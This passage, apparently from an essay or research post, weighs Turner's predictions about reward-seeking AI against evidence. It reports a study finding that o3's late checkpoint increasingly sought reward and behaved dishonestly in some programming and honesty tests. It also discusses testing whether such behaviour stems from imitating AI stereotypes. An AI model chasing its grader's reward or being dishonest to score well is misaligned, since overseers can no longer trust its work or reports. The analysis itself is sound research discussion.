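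None of these results meets all three conditions, so Turner's prediction has held so far. But the conditions are strict, and a model that did whatever its grader rewarded without tampering with the grader would not meet the third, however dishonest it became. The July study gives good evidence that o3's late checkpoint sought reward in this broader sense, at least in some programming and honesty tests, and that it did so more as training went on.

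Turner also predicted where such behaviour would come from. To refute this second prediction, researchers would have to meet the first three conditions and also show that the model was not imitating a stereotype of AI from its training text. They could do this by repeating the result with a model trained without any text about AI, but all the models in these experiments were trained on such text.
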